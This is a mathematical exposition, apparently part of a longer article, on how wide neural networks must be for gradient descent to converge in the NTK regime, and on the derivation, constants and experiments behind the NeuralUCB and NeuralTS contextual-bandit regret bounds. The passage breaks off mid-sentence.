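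Larger initial weights have the same effect. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 4 if it has two layers and by 8 if it has three. Such a network becomes lazy as its initial weights grow, provided that paired units or a similar method keeps the initial output near zero.

A large α keeps the kernel nearly fixed, but it does not make λ₀ positive. The rank of the kernel matrix for *n* points cannot exceed the number of weights, so the model with two weights cannot fit three arbitrary labels at any α. For models with too few weights, Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training still converges at an exponential rate, but only to a local minimum, which may be worse than others further away. Over-parameterisation is therefore necessary for fitting the data, apart from its role in slowing the kernel's change.

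For smooth activation functions, the linearisation error is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared distance the weights travel. The total distance stays at about 1.73 at every width *m*, and the second derivative shrinks as 1/√*m*, so the error does too. Zhu found that measuring movement by the unit that moves furthest makes the bound useless, because the matching second derivative grows as √*m*.

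### How the required width came down

Soon after the work of Du and colleagues, *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved that stochastic gradient descent fits the training data in deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, if the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of samples *n* and the number of layers *L*. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) put this width at *n*²⁴*L*¹². A 2019 theorem by Zou and Gu reduced it to *n*⁸*L*¹². Noy and colleagues calculated that, for a 1,001-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the reduced width still meant 10¹⁷² weights, at a time when the largest reported network had about 10¹¹.

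Later proofs require only one wide layer. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) requires a single layer with as many units as training samples, followed by layers that may have constant width. The proof does not cover ReLU, because its derivative is discontinuous and can be zero.

Nguyen extended the linear-width result to deep ReLU networks in 2021 by tracking only the last hidden layer's activations during training, not the whole NTK matrix. The NTK matrix is a sum of one part per layer, and none of the parts has negative eigenvalues, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least that of the output layer's part, *FF*ᵀ. Here *F* has one row of last-hidden-layer activations for each training input. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the proof can bound the change in *F* without tracking which units switch on or off. *FF*ᵀ can have full rank only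 if the last hidden layer has at least *n* units, and with the right initial weights *n* units are also enough.

Nguyen uses unusual initial weights, setting the output layer to zero and multiplying all the other weights by a constant large enough for the proof to work. The activations are then large but the initial output is zero, as in the scaling argument of Chizat and colleagues. With random weights of the usual size, the required width of a two-layer network rises to *n*²/λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the activations' expected kernel matrix.

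For deeper networks, Nguyen's condition on the width multiplies *n*³ by the cube of the input dimension or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger, though the requirement is usually quoted as *n*³ alone. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, *n*³ is about 10¹⁴, and multiplying by the cube of the input dimension, 3,072, gives between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

Noy and colleagues prevent units from switching on or off during training. A separate random network determines in advance which units are on for each training input, and training adjusts the remaining weights while this pattern stays fixed. The result can be converted into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on the training inputs. Their width of *n*²*L* therefore applies to a different training procedure from the usual one. They also prove that this gated network is equivalent to the NTK at a width linear in *n*. For two-layer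 networks, *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) reduced the required width below *n*² while training both layers.

A network needs at least roughly *n* weights to fit *n* arbitrary labels, and two adjacent layers of width √*n* have *n* weights between them. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) proves that the NTK matrix is well conditioned close to this minimum, for smooth activation functions and random data. Gradient descent then fits the data from a specially chosen initialization. This size requirement is much closer to practice, where, as the paper notes, about a million weights are enough to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

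The estimate of about √*n* units leaves out logarithmic factors, which are large here. The condition requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to be much greater than *n*(log *n*)⁸. For 1,000 samples, √*n* is about 32, but (log *n*)⁸ is about 5 million, so two equal layers would each need more than 72,000 units.

Some theorems reduce the required width by assuming more about the data. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves that gradient flow fits *n* points with only about log *n* hidden units if the input dimension is of order *n*². Random inputs in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so training on one hardly affects the network's outputs on the others. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and the output signs are fixed, the network can fit a label when some unit is active on that input and has an output weight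 with the label's sign. A random unit meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so 41 units are enough to cover 1,000 inputs with 99% probability. But for 1,000 inputs, *n*² is a million dimensions, so those units have 41 million weights and the network is still heavily over-parameterised.

The required width also depends on the task. In classification, the output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, not match a number. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that a width polynomial in log *n* is enough for two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss. Their argument uses a property of two-layer networks that deep ones lack.

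The table lists the main requirements for squared loss. The last column uses *n* = 1,000, *L* = 10, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. It omits constants and logarithms, except that the row for Bombari and colleagues includes logarithms and the row for Zhu includes constants.

| Theorem | What it covers | Required width | At *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | two-layer ReLU | *n*⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 10²⁵ |
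| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | deep ReLU, every layer wide | *n*²⁴*L*¹² | 10⁸⁴ |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | deep ReLU, every layer wide | *n*⁸*L*¹² | 10³⁶ |
| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, 2020 | deep, smooth activation, one wide layer | *n* | 10³ |
| Nguyen, 2021 | deep ReLU, one wide layer, special start | *n* | 10³ |
| Nguyen, 2021 | two-layer ReLU, usual start, favourable data | *n*² | 10⁶ |
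| Noy and colleagues, 2021 | deep gated network | *n*²*L* | 10⁷ |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, 2021 | two layers, both trained | below *n*² | below 10⁶ |
| Bombari and colleagues, 2022 | deep, smooth activation, special start | √*n* (log *n*)⁴ | 7 × 10⁴ |
| *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, 2025 | two-layer ReLU, input dimension of order *n*² | log *n* | 7 |
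| Zhu, 2026 | two-layer tanh, machine-checked | 4.5 × 10⁵ *n*⁴/λ₀⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |

Each of the small widths in the table requires a condition that the larger ones don't, such as special initial weights, smooth activations or nearly perpendicular data. Many of the widths stated without λ₀ also assume data for which the relevant eigenvalue does not shrink, so those widths would be larger if some inputs were nearly identical.

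*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves a weaker result outside the kernel regime. It requires only one wide block near the output, whose width grows in proportion to the number of samples, and allows the weights to move far from their initial values. Under these conditions, gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. Points where the gradient is exactly zero are global minima unless they lie in an exceptional set, but the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches such a minimum.

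### A machine-checked proof

It is easy to make small mistakes in chains of inequalities like these, as the missing factor of 2 shows. Zhu used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof for a two-layer network with the tanh activation and paired initial units. Training adjusts the weights of both layers and leaves the biases fixed. The proof establishes that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the squared error is at most ‖*y*‖² e^(−λ₀*t*/2) at every time *t*.

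The formal proof covers steps that written versions usually skip, such as showing that the gradient flow exists and is unique. It also proves the circular part of the argument in full. The version Zhu first submitted for review left that part out, because it assumed the bound on each unit's movement. The published theorem derives this bound by considering the first time a bound could fail. Zhu also had to formalise the matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard result on sums of random matrices that the Lean library did not contain.

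Because Lean requires every constant, the theorem gives an explicit width for the network. One condition on the width keeps the initial kernel matrix close to its expected value, and another keeps the matrix from drifting during training. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, the condition on the initial matrix requires only about 2 × 10⁸ units, so the width of more than 10¹⁵ given earlier comes entirely from the drift condition. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the drift condition requires between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ units.

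With the constants for tanh, inputs of length 1 and labels of size 1, the drift condition requires a width above roughly 450,000 *n*⁴/λ₀⁴. For 16 points, *n*⁴ is about 65,000, and λ₀ is around 0.05 to 0.06, so 1/λ₀⁴ adds another factor of roughly 100,000. Two points with a λ₀ of 1/3 would still need almost 600 million units.

Writing the proof in Lean also exposed a loose bound in the step about the initial matrix. The Bernstein inequality needs a bound on the variance of each unit's random contribution, and the standard choice is the square of the largest value the contribution can take. Zhu instead used the largest eigenvalue of the average squared contribution, which lowered the bound from 1,024 to about 20 for 16 points. This reduced the estimated width needed to keep the initial matrix within 0.3 of its expected value from 400,108 to between 7,499 and 11,225, a factor of 36 to 53. For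 32 points, the width fell by a factor of 94 to 121.

This does not lower the width that the complete theorem requires, because the drift condition determines that width. Zhu has also not yet used the sharper inequality in the theorem. The inequality has been verified in Lean, but the reductions are numerical estimates for random inputs.

The theorem still assumes squared loss, fixed biases and a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. It covers gradient flow but not gradient descent with finite steps, which Du and colleagues also treat. Its only assumption about the data is that λ₀ is positive. There is a proof of this on paper, but not in Lean, for tanh with Gaussian weights when no two inputs are parallel. The widths above rely on numerical estimates of λ₀.

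## Deriving a regret bound for a neural bandit algorithm

A bandit learner sees rewards only for the actions it takes, so a network that fits every reward so far can still be badly wrong about an action the learner has never tried. To act well, the learner also needs to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. NeuralUCB (Zhou et al.) computes this estimate from the network's gradients, and its regret bound follows from treating those gradients as the features of a linear model.

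### The algorithm

NeuralUCB starts from random weights θ₀ and a matrix *Z*, which has one row and one column per weight and begins as λ times the identity. Each round has five steps:

1. The network predicts the reward *f*(*x*) of every action from its features *x*.
2. The algorithm adds a bonus to each prediction, γ√(*g*(*x*)ᵀ*Z*⁻¹*g*(*x*)/*m*). Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and γ sets how strongly the algorithm explores.
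3. It takes the action with the highest sum and observes the reward.
4. It adds *g*(*x*)*g*(*x*)ᵀ/*m* for that action to *Z*.
5. It returns to θ₀ and runs *J* steps of gradient descent on all the rewards so far. The loss is half the sum of squared errors plus *m*λ/2 times the squared distance from θ₀.

The bonus is large when the gradient at *x* points in a direction that few earlier gradients shared, because the data then provide little information about how the output at *x* should change. The penalty in the last step keeps the weights near θ₀. The output is zero before training because the hidden units start in mirrored pairs and every feature vector contains the same numbers twice.

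Suppose the two inputs 60 degrees apart are the two available actions, λ = 1, and the kernel has its infinite-width values of 1/2 and 1/6. Leaving out γ, both bonuses start at √(1/2) = 0.707. After one observation of the first input, the squared bonus at *x* is

$$K(x,x) - \frac{K(x,x_1)^2}{K(x_1,x_1)+\lambda}.$$

This gives 1/2 − (1/4)/(3/2) = 1/3 at the first input, so its bonus falls to 0.577. At the second input it gives 1/2 − (1/36)/(3/2) = 0.481, so the bonus there is 0.694. After *n* observations of the first input, its bonus is 1/√(*n* + 2), but these observations never reduce the second input's bonus below 0.667, so the learner eventually has to try the second input.

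If the first observation was a reward of 1, the trained linearised network predicts 0.333 for the first input and 0.111 for the second. The penalty pulls both predictions towards zero. With γ = 1, adding the exploration bonuses gives 0.911 and 0.805, so the algorithm repeats the first action. With γ above about 1.9, it tries the second.

### Making the reward linear

The proof begins by finding weights θ\* near θ₀ for which the linearised network gives the true expected reward *h* of every action offered during the run:

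$$h(x_i) = \langle g(x_i;\theta_0),\, \theta^* - \theta_0\rangle \quad \text{for all } TK \text{ feature vectors } x_i.$$

There is one equation for each of *K* actions in each of *T* rounds, and the system has a solution if the kernel matrix of the finite network is invertible. Zhou and colleagues show that a width of order *T*⁴*K*⁴*L*⁶/λ₀⁴, for a network with *L* layers of weights, keeps this matrix above half of its infinite-width limit *H*. The solution closest to θ₀ then satisfies

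$$\sqrt{m}\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert \le \sqrt{2\,h^\top H^{-1}h},$$

where *h* now stands for the list of all *TK* expected rewards. If the two example inputs have expected rewards 1 and 0, then *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h* = 9/4 and the right-hand side is 2.12. In an infinitely wide network the distance itself is 1.5, and the factor of 2 under the root leaves room for the randomness of a finite one.

Only the proof uses the weights θ\*. Training need not find them, and the linear expression may be wrong for any action that never comes up in the run.

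### A region that contains θ\*

Once the reward is linear in known features, results on linear bandits apply. Zhou and colleagues use a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári from 2011, which gives an ellipsoid around the ridge regression estimate that contains θ\* in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from errors that vanish with width and the error from stopping gradient descent after *J* steps, its radius is

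$$\gamma = \nu\sqrt{\log\frac{\det Z}{\det \lambda I} + 2\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

The first term covers the noise in the rewards, whose size is ν. The second covers the bias from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards θ₀. *S* is an upper bound on √(2*h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h*).

In the example, with ν = 1, δ = 0.05 and *S* = 2.12, γ is 2.53 + 2.12 = 4.65 after one observation. The bonus on the second input is 4.65 × 0.694 = 3.2, although no expected reward can exceed 1. The learner would have to observe the first input about 24 times before that input's bonus fell below 1.

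The linear theorem applies to gradients at θ₀ and to the exact solution of a ridge regression, but NeuralUCB uses gradients at the current weights and a network trained for *J* steps. To account for the difference, Zhou and colleagues prove that the trained weights stay within 2√(*t*/(*m*λ)) of θ₀ in round *t*. The gradient changes by a relative amount proportional to the cube root of that distance, because some ReLUs switch on or off. The distance shrinks as 1/√*m*, so the relative change in the gradient shrinks as *m*^(−1/6).

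### The regret of one round

If θ\* lies in the ellipsoid, each action's sum of prediction and bonus is at least its true expected reward, up to the width error. The algorithm takes the action with the highest sum, so that sum is at least the expected reward of the best action. The true reward of the action it took can lie below its own sum by at most two bonuses. The regret of the round is therefore at most

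$$2\gamma\,\sqrt{g^\top Z^{-1} g/m} \;+\; \text{width error}.$$

The algorithm can incur large regret in a round only if its estimate of the chosen action's reward was very uncertain, and taking that action reduces the uncertainty.

### Adding up the bonuses

Let *b* be the bonus of the chosen action without γ. Adding its gradient to *Z* multiplies the determinant of *Z* by exactly 1 + *b*². In the example, the first observation has *b*² = 1/2 and multiplies the determinant by 1.5, and a second observation of the same input has *b*² = 1/3 and brings the total to 2. As log(1 + *u*) is at least *u*/2 for *u* up to 1, the squared bonuses, each capped at 1, sum to at most twice the logarithm of the total growth:

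$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(b_t^2,1) \;\le\; 2\log\frac{\det Z_T}{\det\lambda I}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses is at most √*T* times the square root of this quantity, which gives the √*T* in the regret bound.

*Z* has as many rows as the network has weights, so the determinant seems to depend on the width. A standard identity, det(*I* + *GG*ᵀ/λ) = det(*I* + *G*ᵀ*G*/λ), replaces it with the determinant of a kernel matrix that has one row per observation. The proof then bounds that by the determinant for all *TK* feature vectors, including those of actions the learner never took, and replaces the finite network's kernel with *H*. The effective dimension is this log-determinant, rescaled:

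$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I + H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

If *H* has a few large eigenvalues and the rest are close to zero, *d̃* is roughly the number of large ones, because each adds at most about one logarithm and the rest add almost nothing. If a kernel's features have length at most 1 and lie in a finite-dimensional space, *d̃* is at most the dimension of that space. If the learner chooses between the same two example inputs for 10,000 rounds, *d̃* is 1.7, however many weights the network has.

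Work on kernel bandits often replaces the effective dimension with the maximum information gain, which is half the largest log-determinant the kernel can give on *T* points. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that the two quantities are of the same order up to a logarithmic factor.

### The bound

With ℓ = log(1 + *TK*/λ), the final result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

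$$R_T \le 3\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\tilde d\,\ell+2}\,\Bigl[\nu\sqrt{\tilde d\,\ell+2+2\log(1/\delta)} + 2\sqrt{\lambda}\,S + E_J\Bigr] + 1,$$

where *E_J* is the error from stopping gradient descent after *J* steps. If *S* is no larger than about √*d̃*, the regret is of order *d̃*√*T*, up to logarithms. For a linear reward with *d* features this recovers the known rate of *d*√*T*.

Treating every weight as a feature in the linear bandit bound gives a regret bound of the number of weights times √*T*. For a network with 420 weights and 10,000 rounds, that is 42,000, more than four times the largest possible regret. Using the effective dimension avoids this problem, but the constants still matter. With the two example inputs in every round, expected rewards of 1 and 0, ν = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and perfect training, the bound is about 12,000 after 10,000 rounds. It falls below *T* only after about 15,500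 rounds, and at 100,000 rounds it is about 44,500. The theorem excludes this example because repeated inputs make λ₀ zero, but we can still evaluate the formula.

*E_J* becomes negligible after about 2*TL*/λ steps, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For *T* = 10,000 and a two-layer network with λ = 1, that is roughly half a million full-batch gradient steps per round, if the unspecified constant is 1.

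### What the theorem assumes about the reward

The abstract of the NeuralUCB paper states that it makes no assumption about the reward function "other than boundedness". This is true in the sense that *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h* is finite for any rewards if λ₀ is positive. But *S* must exceed √(2*h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h*), and the bound grows in proportion to *S*. So a reward function that is rough relative to the kernel satisfies the assumptions but gets a weak guarantee.

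For example, if the inputs with expected rewards 1 and 0 are 1 degree apart instead of 60, the smallest valid *S* rises from 2.12 to 18.7. *S* stays bounded if the reward function has a bounded RKHS norm, because *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h* is at most the square of that norm. Zhou and colleagues state the resulting regret bound with the norm unsquared, although their inequality gives the square.

*S* is also an input to the algorithm, since γ depends on it. Its smallest valid value depends on the unknown rewards of every action in the run, including those of future rounds, so a user cannot compute it. If *S* is too small, the ellipsoid may not contain θ\* and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too large, the algorithm explores more than it needs to.

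Later theorems have kept this structure. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) allows delayed rewards and uses the same condition on *S* and the same effective dimension. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) writes the unknown function as linear in the initial gradients and bounds how far training moves the weights. In *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025), the learner keeps several models instead of computing a bonus, and its bound has an extra factor of √*d̃*. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, point out that *d̃* can grow in proportion to *TK*, in which case none of these bounds guarantees anything.

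### How wide the network must be

The theorem itself requires only a width polynomial in *T*, *K*, *L*, 1/λ, 1/λ₀ and a few other quantities. The lemmas are more specific. The one on the ellipsoid requires a width of order

$$T^7 L^{21}\lambda^{-7}(\log m)^3.$$

For *T* = 10,000, the factor *T*⁷ alone is 10²⁸, and with two layers, *L*²¹ multiplies that by about two million. The powers are this high because the error shrinks only as *m*^(−1/6), so the width must be of order *T*⁷ to keep a term of order *T*^(7/6)/*m*^(1/6) small.

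The width condition in the printed lemma is too weak for its proof. The condition in the appendix has an extra factor of 1 + √(*T*/λ) inside the sixth power, which raises *T*⁷ to *T*¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰ for *T* = 10⁴. The corresponding condition by Zhang and colleagues includes this factor. The last line of the regret proof drops all remaining width errors by taking *m* "sufficiently large". The largest is of order *T*^(11/3)/*m*^(1/6), so dropping it requires a width of about *T*²², or 10⁸⁸, before constants and logarithms.

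Zhou and colleagues note that their width condition is probably not tight. At one point, the proof multiplies an error by the largest eigenvalue of *Z*, where the square root of that eigenvalue would be enough. Using the square root would alone lower the exponent from 22 to 19.

### What happened in the experiments

The synthetic experiments used four actions per round, 20 features per action and 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues drew the feature vectors at random from the unit ball and added noise of variance 1 to one of three reward functions:

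$$h_1(x)=10(x^\top a)^2,\qquad h_2(x)=x^\top A^\top A x,\qquad h_3(x)=\cos(3x^\top a).$$

Here *a* is a random vector in the unit ball and *A* is a random matrix. The function *h*₂ averages about 18, so it violates the theorem's condition that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. NeuralUCB retrained its two-layer network of width 20 every 50 rounds on batches of 50.

For the other experiments, Zhou and colleagues turned four classification datasets into bandits with 15,000 rounds. These were covertype (54 features, 7 classes), magic (10 features, 2 classes), statlog (8 features, 7 classes) and the handwritten digits of MNIST (784 features, 10 classes). Each class becomes an action, whose feature vector has the input in the slot for that class and zeros elsewhere. Choosing a wrong class adds 1 to the regret. The network had a width of 100, so on MNIST it had about 784,000 weights. The full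 matrix *Z* would have had over 600 billion entries, so they kept only its diagonal.

"Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration" compares NeuralUCB with seven alternatives, averaging over 10 runs. LinUCB, which assumes a linear reward, failed on nearly all tasks, and a method for generalised linear rewards learned only some of them. NeuralUCB also beat KernelUCB with a standard Gaussian-shaped kernel, although KernelUCB used data from only the first 1,000 rounds to save time. A network with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small fixed probability, did better than the linear methods but worse than NeuralUCB. Picking a network at random from ten trained on different subsets of the data came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets but required more computation.

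The experiments departed from the theorem in their settings as well as in their use of random batches and a diagonal matrix. Zhou and colleagues replaced the formula for γ with a constant, which they tuned over 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the synthetic tasks. On the classification datasets they searched for λ between 0.1 and 0.0001, although the theorem requires λ to be at least 1. For every method they reported the best setting from a grid search, which a deployed learner could not do because it gets only one run.

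The most informative comparison is with NeuralUCB₀, the linearised variant that NeuralUCB beat. It keeps the gradients at θ₀ as fixed features and fits a ridge regression to the rewards in closed form, without training the network. This makes it a kernel method that uses a finite-width version of the NTK. Zhou and colleagues prove a regret bound for it comparable to NeuralUCB's. The ε-greedy network also beat its linearised version.

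If the networks had been as wide as the theorem requires, NeuralUCB and NeuralUCB₀ would have made almost identical predictions, so the advantage of training must come from effects that the proof treats as errors. Zhou and colleagues read the result as evidence that a trained network predicts rewards better than the fixed features of the NTK. The small width may also have contributed, because it gave NeuralUCB₀ only a crude approximation of the NTK. With 20 random units, the kernel value between the two example inputs typically differs from its limit by about a third. A run with the exact infinite-width kernel would separate these two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

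### Sampling instead of adding a bonus

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws a plausible reward for each action from a probability distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the same network and gradient features in an algorithm called NeuralTS. It draws each action's reward from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. The standard deviation is ν√λ times NeuralUCB's bonus without the factor γ, where ν sets the amount of exploration.

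Earlier neural versions of Thompson sampling often drew the network's weights at random. NeuralTS instead draws one number per action, which takes much less computation when the network has many weights.

In the two-point example with λ = 1 and ν = 1, after one reward of 1 for the first input, the two distributions have means of 0.333 and 0.111 and standard deviations of 0.577 and 0.694. NeuralTS then takes the second action about 40% of the time, whereas NeuralUCB with γ = 1 always repeats the first. The random draws matter most when feedback is delayed. Zhang and colleagues delivered rewards in batches, so the algorithms could update only after each batch, and the regret of NeuralUCB rose much faster with batch size than that of NeuralTS. Between updates, NeuralUCB repeats the same action whenever the context is the same, while NeuralTS keeps trying different ones.

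A random draw can fall below the true reward, so the argument about the regret of one round no longer works. Zhang and colleagues instead prove that the draw for any given action exceeds that action's true reward with probability at least 1/(4*e*√π), about 5%, up to the width error. In each round, the algorithm therefore has at least roughly a 5% chance of taking an action whose regret is small compared with its uncertainty. The regret is again of order *d̃*√*T*, with larger constants and an additional factor that is about 7 for 10,000 rounds and four actions. The proof uses the same weights θ\* and needs a final width of about *T*¹⁹, compared with *T*²² for NeuralUCB. Zhang and colleagues used a width of 100 and attributed the gap to the limits of current NTK theory.

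The table gives the regret on six classification datasets, averaged over 20 runs. Regret here is the number of wrong answers in 10,000 rounds (8,124 rounds for mushroom). Both neural algorithms used a diagonal matrix, and the kernel method stopped training after 1,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Adult | Covertype | Magic | MNIST | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 4,062 | 8,571 |
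| Linear UCB | 2,098 | 3,223 | 2,604 | 2,544 | 563 | 967 |
| Kernel UCB | 2,080 | 3,546 | 2,407 | 3,596 | 199 | 167 |
| Ten networks, one picked at random | 2,097 | 3,067 | 2,269 | 1,766 | 132 | 212 |
| ε-greedy network | 2,329 | 3,334 | 2,382 | 1,893 | 323 | 682 |
| NeuralUCB | 2,062 | 3,012 | 2,033 | 2,072 | 160 | 339 |
| NeuralTS | 2,093 | 2,999 | 2,037 | 1,583 | 115 | 232 |

NeuralTS or NeuralUCB had the lowest average regret on every dataset except shuttle, where the kernel method's was lowest. On adult, a linear model did almost as well as any network. NeuralUCB's regret also varied a lot between runs. The reported spread was 922 around an average of 2,072 on MNIST, and 386 around an average of 339 on shuttle. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS took two to three times as long to run as the ε-greedy network because they compute a gradient for every action.

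### Exploring only in the last layer

*CAE* (2025) reports that the computation required by NeuralUCB and NeuralTS grows with the cube of the number of weights, because they invert *Z*. A less computationally demanding approach treats the activations of the last hidden layer as features and computes the bonus from those alone. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek found in 2018 that separating feature learning from uncertainty estimation in this way worked well, but they did not prove a regret bound.

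Xu and colleagues proved one for an algorithm called Neural-LinUCB. It fits the output weights by ridge regression, computes the bonus from a small matrix with one row per last-layer feature, and retrains the hidden layers only once every *H* rounds. With *d* features in the last layer, the bound has the form

$$R_T \lesssim d\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{\ell_{\text{Lip}}\,T}{m^{1/6}}\,\lVert r-\tilde r\rVert_{H^{-1}},$$

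where *r* lists the true rewards, *r̃* lists the network's predictions for them and *H* is again the kernel matrix. The first term is the regret of a linear bandit. The second arises because the features are still changing, so the reward is never exactly linear in them. If ℓ_Lip and the norm are constants, a width of *T*³ brings the second term down to √*T*. For the 15,000 rounds in the experiments that means 3 × 10¹² units, and Xu and colleagues used 2,000.

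Neither constant is safe to assume. The norm depends on how well the network predicts rewards during the run, which is part of what a regret bound should establish. If the errors are 0.1 on each of 40,000 feature vectors and fall along directions in which *H* has an eigenvalue of 0.1, the norm is about 63.

The constant ℓ_Lip limits how much the initial gradients at two inputs can differ, relative to the distance between the inputs. But the gradients grow as √*m* in this scaling. Under the kernel matrix that Zhou and colleagues use, the gradients at the two example inputs are about 1.2√*m* apart, while the inputs are 1 apart. If ℓ_Lip also grows as √*m*, the second term no longer shrinks as the network gets wider, and the bound becomes vacuous. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024), which accounts for the noise level of the rewards, makes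 the same assumption.

Neural-LinUCB does better in practice than this bound suggests. Its regret was significantly lower than NeuralUCB's on statlog, magic and covertype. It took 783 seconds on statlog, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB, and was 2.6 times faster on magic and 3.5 times faster on covertype. However, NeuralUCB again ran with a diagonal matrix, which Xu and colleagues consider one likely reason for its higher regret, so the comparison does not show how it would have done with the full matrix.

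Last-layer methods are now so common that the name NeuralUCB often refers to one of them. In *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026), both NeuralUCB and NeuralTS compute their uncertainty from last-hidden-layer features instead of the full gradient. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), a system that chooses workflows for language-model agents, outperformed a NeuralUCB that uses only last-layer gradients, even though its own method computes a linear bonus separately from the network's training and has no regret guarantee. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues doesn't cover these two versions of NeuralUCB, because its proof needs the gradients of all layers to make the reward linear.

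## Checking whether a bandit regret bound is informative

A regret bound is uninformative if it is at least *T*, since regret over *T* rounds cannot exceed *T* when expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. This can happen because the bound grows too fast with *T*, or because its constants are too large for the number of rounds in a real run.

For 10,000 rounds with four actions, noise of size 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and *S* = 1, the NeuralUCB regret bound is below 10,000 only if log det(*I* + *H*) is below about 19, which corresponds to an effective dimension below about 1.8.

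Random contexts are far above that limit. With one hidden layer, the kernel matrix that Zhou and colleagues use has entries 0.32 + 0.75*u* + 0.32*u*² + …, where *u* is the dot product of two unit inputs. No later coefficient is negative, so dropping the later terms can only lower the log-determinant. For 40,000 random inputs in 20 dimensions, the linear term has 20 eigenvalues of about 1,500, which add 20 × log 1,501 ≈ 146 to the log-determinant. The quadratic term has 209 eigenvalues of about 58, which add about 850. The log-determinant is therefore at least about 1,000, and the bound is at least 320,000, or 32 times the largest possible regret. The linear term alone would give a bound of about 53,000, which also exceeds the largest possible regret, so bounds for linear bandits have part of the same problem.

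### How fast the information gain grows

More rounds help make the regret bound informative only if the log-determinant grows slowly enough. Suppose the *i*-th eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on *n* points is about *n* × *i*^(−β). This eigenvalue adds log(1 + *n* *i*^(−β)) to the log-determinant, and that term is sizeable only while *i* is below *n*^(1/β). The log-determinant therefore grows as *n*^(1/β), up to a logarithmic factor.

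For the ReLU kernel on the unit sphere in *d* dimensions, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, with about *k*^(*d*−2) independent ones of degree *k* and eigenvalues proportional to *k*^(−*d*). There are about *k*^(*d*−1) eigenfunctions of degree up to *k*, so the *i*-th largest eigenvalue falls as *i*^(−*d*/(*d*−1)) and the information gain Γ grows as *T*^((*d*−1)/*d*). *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) gives the same exponent for the best known upper bound.

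The NeuralUCB regret bound is of order Γ√*T*, while some other algorithms have bounds of order √(Γ*T*). The table gives both for 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimension *d* | Γ grows as | Γ√*T* | √(Γ*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *T*^0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | *T*^0.67 | 46,000 | 2,200 |
| 10 | *T*^0.9 | 400,000 | 6,300 |
| 20 | *T*^0.95 | 630,000 | 7,900 |

For *d* = 20, Γ√*T* grows as *T*^1.45, so the average loss per round that it allows increases with *T*. The other bound grows as *T*^0.975, only slightly slower than *T*, so halving the average loss per round that it allows takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many rounds.

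Smoother activation functions make the eigenvalues fall faster. If each unit raises its ReLU output to the power *s*, the exponent of Γ drops to (*d* − 1)/(*d* + 2*s* − 2). With *s* = 2 and *d* = 20, √(Γ*T*) is about 5,300. Γ√*T* grows more slowly than *T* only if *d* is less than 2*s*, so in 20 dimensions *s* must be at least 11.

### Rewards that empty the bound

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* shows how an adversary who fixes the contexts and rewards before the run can make the bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS at least linear in *T*. Write *G* for log det(*I* + *H*/λ). Without constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

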